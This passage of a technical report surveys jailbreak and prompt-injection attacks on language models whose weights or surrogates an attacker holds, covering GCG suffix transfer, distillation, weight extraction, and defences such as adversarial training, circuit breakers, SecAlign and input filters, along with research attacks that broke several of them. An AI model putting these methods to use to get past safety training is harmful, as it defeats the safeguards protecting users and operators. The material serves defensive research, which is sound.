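| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 74% |

Services often round a model's weights, which is called quantisation, to save memory and run the model more cheaply. This apparently does little to stop an attacker who has the full-precision weights. In tests on four model families, adding a reminder to behave responsibly, or examples of refusals, also made little difference, lowering PGP's success rate by only two to five percentage points. This suggests that a good attack can still work under instructions it wasn't optimised for, which also helps attackers with exact copies.

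The main doubt is whether these targets resemble real commercial models. The team trained each one for a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples, which took about 45 minutes on eight processors for a model with 7 billion weights. They report similar results when they varied the length and speed of training, but a large company may train for much longer and add its own safety data. PGP still succeeded 52% to 64% of the time on models with 70 billion weights, but the team fine-tuned those only with a method that leaves the original weights fixed, so the targets had probably changed less.

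### Imitations

An attacker who can't get the weights of a model or its parent can train another model to imitate it. This is called distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, explains that the term's meaning has changed somewhat since Google researchers developed the original method in 2015 for image and speech recognition. One common use today is to have a strong model write training data for another.

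In the 2015 method, the new model learned from all the probabilities that the old one computed. If the old model assigns a picture probabilities of 70% wolf, 25% dog and 5% cat, the new one gets more information than it would from the word "wolf" alone. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot usually gets only the text of its answers. They can train another model to give similar answers, but they learn much less about how close the original came to answering differently, which is what an attacker would most like to know.

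The NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say DeepSeek used the results to train its R1 and V3 models and Alibaba used them to improve its Qwen models, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They accept that distillation is also a legitimate research technique, but object to its use to extract restricted capabilities in breach of the American companies' terms.

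The advisory's summary describes the harm as lost technology and a threat to US technological leadership. The campaigns could also help people who want to attack the American models. DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download a model that learned partly from Claude or GPT without running their own distillation campaign.

It is unclear how well such a model would work as a surrogate. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model, so most of what these models learned probably came from elsewhere. These models also have their own designs and starting weights. There seems to be no published test of whether attacks on them transfer unusually well to the American models.

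Smaller systems provide some evidence that attacks on an imitation can carry over to the original. Researchers used replicas of Proofpoint's email protection and of public translation services to find inputs that fooled the originals. But an email filter outputs a score, which is much easier to imitate than the full behaviour of a chatbot.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) ran the most direct test on language models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They studied 33 jailbreaks on 20 open models and found that transfer was more common between models that represented harmless prompts in similar ways. To test whether the similarity was a cause, they made models more alike by distillation on harmless prompts, and jailbreaks then transferred more often. An operator who blocks only harmful conversations would therefore not stop someone from building a useful surrogate.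 Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character transferred far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher.

An attacker might try to recover the weights themselves from the model's answers, which researchers call model extraction. The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) came closest to this with commercial language models, but it recovered only the final layer, which converts the model's last hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

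Their method relies on the hidden state being much shorter than the list of scores. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. For each answer, the model multiplies those two numbers by a fixed matrix to get five scores. Any third list of scores is then a weighted sum of the first two, provided neither of those is a multiple of the other. An outsider can find the length of the hidden state by collecting lists until every new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The lists also determine the final layer, except for a change of coordinates that can't be determined from outputs.

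"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the final layers of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models for less than $20, and showed that Ada's hidden state has 1,024 numbers and Babbage's has 2,048. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it recovered only the length of the hidden state, and estimated that recovering the whole final layer would cost under $2,000. The attack needed more information about token scores than ordinary users do, so OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response.

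An attacker can't run the gradient searches described earlier with only the final layer. To learn how a change in the prompt affects the answer, the attacker has to trace the gradient back through every layer, and a large language model has dozens. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 agreed that it was very uncertain how feasible extraction and similar attacks were, or would become. For now, an attacker who wants an exact copy of a closed model needs the file containing its weights.

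### Unrelated models

Attackers without any of these copies can develop attacks on whatever open models they have and hope they carry over to the target. The idea gained attention in 2023, when Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open chat models and tried them on commercial chatbots. They used versions of Vicuna, then added versions of Guanaco. The table gives success rates on 388 harmful requests. For the last row, the team tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked.

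| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34% | 35% | 3% | 0% | 32% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47% | 29% | 38% | 2% | 36% |
| Several suffixes | 87% | 47% | 48% | 2% | 66% |

These results surprised many people, because the attackers had never seen the weights of the commercial models. But Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this might explain why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models. The PaLM 2 result counts against that explanation, since Google's model had no such connection and was almost as vulnerable to the Vicuna suffix.

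The figures are now mainly of historical interest. Claude 2 already resisted nearly all the suffixes in 2023, and developers have since trained their models on many attacks of this kind. The two-model search by Tan and colleagues suggests that attacks carry over less well, even for open models that are a few years old.

Jailbreak images transfer even less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open vision-language models. They optimised images to jailbreak one model or a group of models. The images worked on those models but hardly ever on others, even others with the same vision network or language model.

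The researchers found partial transfer only between models that had started from identical weights and received slightly different training data, and between versions of one model saved at different points in its training. They could also improve transfer to a particular target by optimising an image on a larger group of very similar models.

This fits the results for ancestors, since in both cases the best surrogate had shared most of the target's training. It also limits the advantage of attacking through images. A picture has so many adjustable values that the search can probably find a solution that depends on tiny details of one model. This makes the attack easy with an exact copy, but the details of any other copy are likely to differ from the target's.

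In more recent work on text, Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on a small open model and sent the resulting suffixes to Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed target. The attack succeeded on 15% of requests from one standard collection and 6% of those from another.

They name two different source models in their paper, Tulu3-8B-DPO (a version of Llama 3.1) in the description of the method and Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results and appendix. The second is almost certainly right. They also report how much success each attack gained per TFLOP. Dividing the final success rate by this figure gives a rough estimate of the computation used, which is about 31 TFLOP for the transferred attack, 39 for GCG on the small Qwen model and 520 for GCG on Tulu3.

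Alibaba made both Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-8B, so the two aren't strictly unrelated, and the 15% may be too high for a model from another developer. On the other hand, the result may have been limited by the source model, which had only a sixteenth as many weights as the target, and by the team's decision to stop each search after ten steps. Success on the target levelled off within those steps, and the team take this as a sign that more computation wouldn't have helped. But ten steps can change at most half of a 20-token suffix, so a full search might still have found better suffixes.

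A low transfer rate is less of an obstacle for an attacker who can try many inputs. If each suffix had an independent 15% chance of working, at least one of 20 would work 96% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because a target that resists one suffix is more likely to resist the next. The attacker would also have to make all 20 attempts on the operator's servers, losing the privacy that makes a copy valuable. An attacker who can get only one document in front of the target has a single attempt, and can't learn which suffix to choose by testing on an unrelated model.

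Attacks can also transfer when a person understands the idea behind them and adapts it to another model. The adversary that beat KataGo rarely won against other Go programs, but people who understood its ring strategy could adapt it for use against those programs. Most adversarial suffixes are meaningless strings, so people can learn much less from them.

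## Training models to resist optimised inputs

A developer can run these searches on their own model before releasing it, then train the model on whatever inputs they find. This is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a training input, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the training data. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each pixel value by up to ε. The inner part is an attack that searches for the allowed change that produces the highest loss. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

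In practice the developer alternates between searching for the variant with the highest loss and updating the weights to reduce that loss. Suppose a picture has three allowed variants with losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 2.5. The search finds the third, and a weight update cuts its loss to 0.4. But the same update might raise the loss of the second variant to 0.9, so the developer has to search again with the new weights.

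Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using seven steps of projected gradient descent for each picture. They then attacked it using different copies:

| Network used for the search | Steps | Accuracy of the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 87.3% |
| The network itself | 7 | 50.0% |
| The network itself | 20 | 45.8% |
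| A second network trained in the same way | 7 | 64.2% |
| The same design with ordinary training | 7 | 86.0% |

An attacker with the model's exact weights did much more damage than one with a similar network, and an ordinarily trained network was almost useless as a surrogate. Training against attacks lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was 95.2% with ordinary training. It also required a large network, because small ones trained against strong attacks gave every picture the same label.

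### Cost and coverage

Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) reduced the computation by updating the weights after every attack step instead of waiting for the attack to finish. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes that this method still took over ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training takes minutes, and two days on the much larger ImageNet, where ordinary training takes hours.

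Adversarial training takes far more computation for text. By the formula used earlier, a 500-step GCG search on a 100-token prompt takes about 22,000 times as much computation as training on that prompt once.

The training also covers only the changes in S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with an ε of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply for changes just beyond that limit. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found that training against one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to another, and proved that such a trade-off must exist in a simple statistical setting. A digit classifier trained in that study against three kinds at once got only 50% of attacked digits right. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that covering several kinds also multiplies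 the computation needed for the search by the number of kinds.

The same thing happens with language models. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of Mistral 7B adversarially trained against GCG. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of harmful requests with this version, compared with 88.7% with the ordinary chat version. PAIR, which rewrites requests in natural language, succeeded on 59.9%, compared with 69.5%. The two versions differ in other training too, but that is unlikely to explain why GCG's success rate fell so much more than PAIR's.

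### Attacks on embeddings and activations

The developer can avoid searching for adversarial tokens by altering the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) uses gradient descent to optimise the embeddings of a harmful request, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. A second loss, on ordinary data, keeps the model useful. This method takes orders of magnitude less computation than searching for tokens, and the resulting models also resisted attacks made of real text.

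*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) trains a model to resist attacks on its internal activations. It treats the model as two parts, one that turns text into activations and another that turns activations into a reply. Each training example has a prompt, a harmless reply and a harmful one. The inner search finds a small vector that makes the harmful reply likely when added to the activations between the two parts, and the outer step trains the model to give the harmless reply anyway. If many different attack prompts work by changing the activations in similar ways, the developer may not have to find the prompts themselves.

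Some theory supports this hope. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves, for a simplified kind of language model, that training against larger changes to the embeddings gives a better bound on the damage from text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a result that the length of suffix a model can resist grows with the square of the suffix length used in training, so doubling the length in training would be enough to resist suffixes four times as long.

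But activation training also has a set S, the vectors up to a certain size, and an attacker may find text that moves the activations further than that. Rando and colleagues observe that nobody can formally measure the security of such methods and that the first evaluations of some defences for language models were too optimistic.

### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues took a different approach, which involves no attacks during training. Their circuit breakers change what happens inside the model when it starts to produce harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. The training compares the activations of the original model, h, with those of the new one, h′, and minimises

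c₁ × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ × ‖h − h′‖

The first term applies only to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so reducing it turns the new activations away from the old ones. If the original model has the activation (3, 4) on a harmful sentence, a new activation of (4, −3) would bring this term to zero. The second term applies to ordinary text and keeps the activations where they were. The first term's weight, c₁, is larger than the second's at first, and the two weights are equal by the end of training.

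These are the attack success rates that Zou and colleagues reported:

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the opening of the reply | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

The models' scores on a test of conversation quality barely changed.

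The last row made other researchers suspicious, because an attacker who can set the embeddings to any values should always succeed. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated that attack with three changes. They used gradient sign steps, started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, and checked 20 replies per request. The first two changes raised the success rate to 57% on Mistral and 52% on Llama 3, and the third raised both to 100%.

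This method requires feeding embeddings directly to the model, so an attacker couldn't use it on a target that accepts only text, but it did show that the harmful abilities were still there. Later attacks used text. Changing GCG to reward the whole answer raised its success rate on Llama 3 from 2% to 23%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) then reported an attack that succeeded on every request using only the model's outputs and their probabilities.

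### Preference training against prompt injection

*SecAlign* (2024) trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The software puts special markers around this text and removes any copies of the markers from within it. The developer then builds training examples automatically. For example, if the user asks for a recipe and the untrusted text reads "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?", the preferred reply is the recipe and the rejected one is about yoga.

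The training uses a standard formula, direct preference optimisation:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(r)/π₀(r)] )

π(w) and π(r) are the probabilities that the model now gives to the preferred and rejected replies, π₀ gives the same probabilities before training, and σ is the logistic function. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and the rejected reply becomes a billion times less likely while the preferred one stays the same, the loss falls to 0.12. A billion sounds like a lot, but halving the probability of each token in a 30-token reply is enough.

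According to *May I have your Attention?*, SecAlign cut the success rates of both handwritten injections and GCG to near zero. The paper then broke the defence by using the model's attention to find a better starting point for GCG.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign also made large models much less useful. The training always put the injected instruction last, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's. A 70-billion-weight Llama model trained that way completed 15.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of assistants that use tools. Moving about half of the training injections to the start of the text raised this to 84.5%, compared with 59.8% for the undefended model. AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded 1.9% of the time against the retrained model.

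Fixed injections are a weak test, though. Nasr and colleagues used an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, which succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo. The AI-designed algorithm in *Claudini* succeeded in all 50 of its tests against the 70-billion-weight version.

### Longer reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has more chance to notice that an instruction doesn't come from the user. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues let two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, think for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks. The success rate fell across a variety of attacks, in many cases towards zero, but there were important exceptions where more reasoning didn't help.

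Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden from the attacker. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. An attacker with a copy of the target model can read the copy's reasoning even if the operator hides the target's.

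*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. So extra reasoning seems useful alongside other defences but a poor substitute for them.

Reasoning also increases the computation needed for the attacker's search. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning after a 100-token prompt, testing one candidate takes about 51 times as much computation as running the prompt alone. The attacker also can't compute an exact gradient through tokens that the model picks at random. But the operator has to run the same reasoning on every ordinary request.

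### Guarantees from random noise

The evidence for all these defences comes from tests, and a better attack can overturn it. For image classifiers there is a method with a mathematical guarantee, called randomised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

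Here f is the original classifier, and each pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the label can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

R = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

p₁ is the probability of the most common label under noise, p₂ is that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With s at 0.5, p₁ at 84% and p₂ at 16%, R is about 0.5. The proof works because a small shift of the picture only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't turn a large majority into a minority. It holds for any attacker, including one with the weights. In practice the operator estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee is itself only probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial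 Examples* (2020) explains.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes smaller than 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all the pixel values. This limit is tiny. Changing 150,000 values by 1/255 each, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, gives a change of about 1.5. An attack like the one on the panda picture would therefore fall well outside the guarantee.

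The guarantee doesn't extend to chatbots, for two reasons. First, it requires a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, and an attacker who plants a web page can write anything. A developer might prove that changing three words of a prompt never affects a filter's output, but the proof wouldn't cover a change of four words. Second, the guarantee requires a definite label that should stay the same, while a chatbot's reply can be acceptable or harmful in countless ways.

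### Defences that hid the gradient

Many defences failed because they obfuscated the gradient, making it harder to use, without removing the weakness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, all with claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

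Some defences first process the picture with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real rounding step forwards but compute the gradient as if rounding left the picture unchanged. This estimate is slightly wrong, but good enough over many iterations of the attack. If a defence alters the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

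The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues didn't hide the gradient. The trained model kept 47% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues couldn't refute the claims made for this defence, and they also listed signs of a hidden gradient. One sign is that an attack without the weights does better than one with them. Another is that an unlimited attack sometimes fails, which Schwinn and Geisler noticed about circuit breakers six years later.

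### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues did much the same for language models. They took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and chose an attack for each. In one method, an attacker model was given a description of the defence, wrote an attack, received a score and tried again, up to five times in each of 32 sessions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to update the model's weights according to which attacks worked. Another method kept a pool of promising attacks and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite them.

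| Defence | Attack | What the attack used | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ways of marking or repeating the user's request | Search | Outputs | Above 95% |
| RPO, an optimised defensive prompt | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities | 98% |
| RPO | GCG | Weights | 96% |
| Circuit breakers | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities | 100% |
| StruQ, training on example injections | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities | Every case tested |
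| Meta-SecAlign | Search | Outputs | 96% |
| Data Sentinel, a hidden test question | Reinforcement learning | Output probabilities | Every case tested |
| MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | Outputs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |
| Four separate filters | Search | Outputs and filter scores | 71% for one, above 90% for three |

Only the GCG attack needed the model's weights, and it did slightly worse than reinforcement learning on the same defence. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions but had no access to its weights, and they beat all 40 challenges. The researchers compared automated search with the participants on a subset of the challenges, where the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants as a group succeeded 100%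 of the time.

So an attacker doesn't need a copy to beat these defences, but would still benefit from one. The success rates were measured with many attempts allowed per case, up to 160 in the reinforcement learning attacks. An operator who saw that many attempts might well block the account, but wouldn't see attempts made on a copy.

Nasr and colleagues draw on work with image classifiers, where training on a fixed collection of attacks fails against new ones. Only training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has produced real robustness there, and only against the kinds of attack the search covers.

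### How the computation compares

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation attackers and defenders need. They trained language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights to classify text, for example to detect spam, and attacked them with GCG and other methods. In each round of adversarial training, they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

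Five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Size alone was a less reliable defence. Among models without adversarial training, one with 6.7 billion weights was easier to attack on the spam task than one with 124 million. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that size doesn't predict robustness to jailbreaks among seven models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

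For any one model, the attacker had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than twice as much computation as before. As a hypothetical example, if the attacker's computation grows as the square root of the defender's, a defender who uses 100 times as much forces the attacker to use only ten times as much.

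But larger models were harder to attack after the same relative amount of training. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will take more computation than defending it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grows as the number of weights to the power 0.60. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for the defence. Its initial training takes ten times as much, because these models all trained on the same amount of text, so the defence takes less computation relative to initial training as models grow.

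It is unclear whether this applies to chatbots, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models. The attack figures also include a separate search for every email, while the defender's training covers all emails at once. The attack would need much less compute if a single suffix worked on many emails. No model of any size reliably learned to resist adversarial text at the start of an email after training with it at the end.

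### Whether defenders can win

The developer has white-box access to the model before a thief does. They can run every known attack on it before release, including attacks designed by AI, and train it on the results. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes this combination of automated attacks and adversarial training as common practice in industry.

Some methods from 2026 search for new attacks during training. *CoER* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender against current and earlier versions of each other. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains the defender over whole tasks, because an early mistake with a tool can determine what the assistant reads next. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded less often on open models, even with a new attacker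 trained against each defended model.

These methods mostly train against attacks that another language model writes. An attacker with the weights may get around this training by searching for strings no writer would produce. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to GCG. Later training can also undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked Tulu 3, an open model, after each stage of its training. GCG succeeded within ten steps on 31% of requests after the first stage of safety training, 52% after preference training and 54% after reinforcement learning.

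The strongest argument against the defenders is that an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defender has to show that none exists, as Athalye and colleagues point out. The thief also searches after training has finished, when the defender can no longer change the stolen copy's weights. If each search had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 searches would have a 95% chance of finding at least one working input.

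*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The models resisted most attacks, and disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, but attacks that adapted to the models' replies still broke them reliably. Newer versions weren't always more robust. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually beat every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence it didn't beat used ordinary code to check the model's outputs.

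Attackers are improving too. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept training the attacking model while it worked on each request, which raised its average success rate within 120 attempts from 55.9% to 72.4%.

If a model has only a few kinds of weakness, a developer can find and fix them before release. But each repair to KataGo left it open to a new version of the ring attack, which suggests that there may be too many weaknesses to fix this way, though a game program may be a poor guide to language models.

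Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders, as in other areas of computer security, should aim to make attacks require more resources than they are worth, and shouldn't expect perfect robustness. This goal is more realistic, but it works less well against a state with a stolen model. The 500-step search on a trillion-weight copy took about 45 minutes on 25 processors. Training that made the search need a thousand times as much computation would extend this to about a month on the same processors.

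## Protecting the deployed system when a copy is loose

After a theft, the operator can't change the stolen copy but still controls the deployed model and the software around it. They can replace the model, check its inputs and limit what it can do.

### Replacing the stolen model

Retiring a stolen model and training another may not stop attacks, because the new model may have much the same weaknesses. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested this on image classifiers in *Post-breach Recovery*. Attacks optimised on the stolen model worked on it 97.2% of the time and on its replacement 86.6% of the time, even though the team had added unrelated pictures to the replacement's training data to make it different.

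Their system, Neo, therefore filters inputs as well. An attack tuned closely to the stolen model usually fits the replacement less well. Neo runs each picture through both models, takes the label that the replacement chooses, and compares the losses for that label:

gap = loss on the replacement − loss on the stolen model

If the stolen model gives the attacker's label a probability of 99.9% and the replacement gives it 40%, the gap in loss is about 0.9. For an ordinary picture, the two models should be about equally confident, so the gap is close to zero. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of ordinary pictures, Neo caught at least 99.3% of attacks after one theft.

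An attacker who also steals the replacements can use all the stolen versions together to search for an adversarial input, which then fits each version less tightly. After seven thefts, the filter caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Shan and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if no more than 20% of attacks worked, and by that standard Neo could recover from about 7 to 11 thefts, depending on the task and the attack. They also tried seven attacks designed to evade the filter, most of which reduced the number of thefts Neo could recover from by less than one. The filter has to run every stolen version on every input, so after seven thefts a CIFAR-10 picture took 35 milliseconds instead of 5.

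Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, chose the replacements more carefully. They trained 50 versions of a classifier, attacked each one using the versions already stolen, and deployed the one that resisted best. On CIFAR-10, attacks optimised on one version worked on another 19% of the time on average. But an attacker with the first seven versions succeeded against the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter reduced this to 22.5%.

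Nobody is likely to train 50 versions of a leading language model from scratch. Both studies also assume that the operator detects the theft, and neither tested language models. A similar filter for a chatbot might compare the probabilities the old and new models assign to a command, but running both would roughly double the computation.

Training the existing model further takes less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image against an early version of a vision-language model, and a judge scored the replies at about 87.5% for harmful helpfulness. After two more passes through the same training data, replies to the same image scored about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack. But an image optimised on eight models closely related to the target worked on most targets almost as well as one optimised on the target itself, so an attacker who collects successive versions can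 recover much of the effectiveness lost with each update. Text attacks may also survive further training better than image attacks, since the PGP attack still succeeded on about three-quarters of requests after light fine-tuning.

### Choosing a model at random

An operator can also run several models and pick one at random for each request. Suppose an adversarial input succeeds on the copied model 95% of the time and transfers to each of three others 15% of the time. If the operator picks among all four at random, the input succeeds (95 + 15 + 15 + 15) / 4 = 35% of the time.

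Choosing at random among the four models lowers the attack's success rate from 95% to 35%, but retiring the copied model and using only the other three would lower it to 15%. Keeping all four makes sense mainly when the operator doesn't know which model the attacker has. Random choice also helps less against an attacker who can try again. With a new random choice each time, the attacker has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The benefit depends heavily on how often the attack transfers to the other models. If it transfers 60% of the time instead of 15%, random choice lowers the success rate only to 69%.

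Shan and colleagues point out that models deployed together can all leak in a single break-in. An attacker who holds all four models can search for one input that works on all of them. If that input succeeds 90% of the time on each model, it also succeeds 90% of the time when the operator picks a model at random, so random selection gives no protection against it. The search may not take longer than an attack on one model. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised a single image against eight models at once, and it worked on all eight after about as many steps as an attack on one.

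Choosing at random between two image classifiers can give less protection against attack than using one. Earlier work had reported that a random choice between two adversarially trained classifiers gave about 15 percentage points more accuracy under attack than a single one. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual test was flawed because it averaged the loss over the two models. This amounts to attacking an averaged model instead of the real ones, so the test could miss inputs that fooled one of them. Under an attack designed for random choice, the pair did worse than the single classifier. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) identified conditions under which random choice does help.

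Low transfer rates may not last, either. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreak images hardly ever transferred between unrelated models, but *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a method whose images do transfer.

A more expensive option is to run all four models on every request and act only if they agree. In the example, the input would fool all four 0.3% of the time if its successes were independent, which they probably aren't. Even if an attacker held all the models and had an input that worked 90% of the time on each, it would fool all four only 66% of the time under the same assumption. The method suits only outputs that software can compare exactly, such as a command in a fixed format.

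### PGP-Guard

Tan and colleagues, who developed the PGP attack, also propose a defence called PGP-Guard for companies that fine-tune a public model. Because the attacker has the public model, the company secretly rearranges the model's weights before fine-tuning it. The rearrangement doesn't change what the model does.

The method first reorders the units inside a layer. Suppose two units output 3 and 5, and the next step multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results to get 11. If the company swaps the units and their multipliers together, the answer is still 11. The method also rescales numbers in the attention heads, for example by doubling one set and halving the set it multiplies. A secret key determines the order and the scales.

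The table shows PGP's success rates on fine-tuned models that have no defence, the best of six existing defences for each parent, or PGP-Guard.

| Parent | No defence | Best existing defence | PGP-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70% | 55% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 61% | 28% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 89% | 67% | 31% |
| Gemma 7B | 67% | 47% | 23% |

The fine-tuned models did their ordinary tasks about as well as before. Tan and colleagues also tested an attacker who guesses keys at random and fine-tunes a stand-in model for each guess. The best of ten guesses gave an average success rate of 29.9%, and each guess took about 12 processor-hours.

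It isn't clear why the defence works so well. Tan and colleagues say that it changes the model's internal representations, but reordering the units should make almost no difference by itself, because fine-tuning treats all units alike and would produce the same model in a different order. The rescaling probably matters more. A training step of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one, so the fine-tuned model may end up further from its parent. If so, other ways of moving the model away from its parent might work as well.

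PGP-Guard doesn't help if the attacker steals the deployed model itself, because they can search on that model directly. Tan and colleagues also accept that someone with its weights could approximate the key.

### Screening inputs

GCG's suffixes are mostly gibberish, which a filter can detect by measuring perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token. A text's perplexity is 20 if the model gives every token a probability of 5%, and 5,000 if it gives every token 0.02%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000.

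*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that checks ten tokens at a time. The filter caught every GCG attack on five open models but also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions. That is too many to reject, so the paper suggests sending flagged prompts to further checks. The paper also tested having another model paraphrase each prompt first. Paraphrasing will probably change an attack's exact string of tokens, but it can also make the answers to ordinary prompts worse.

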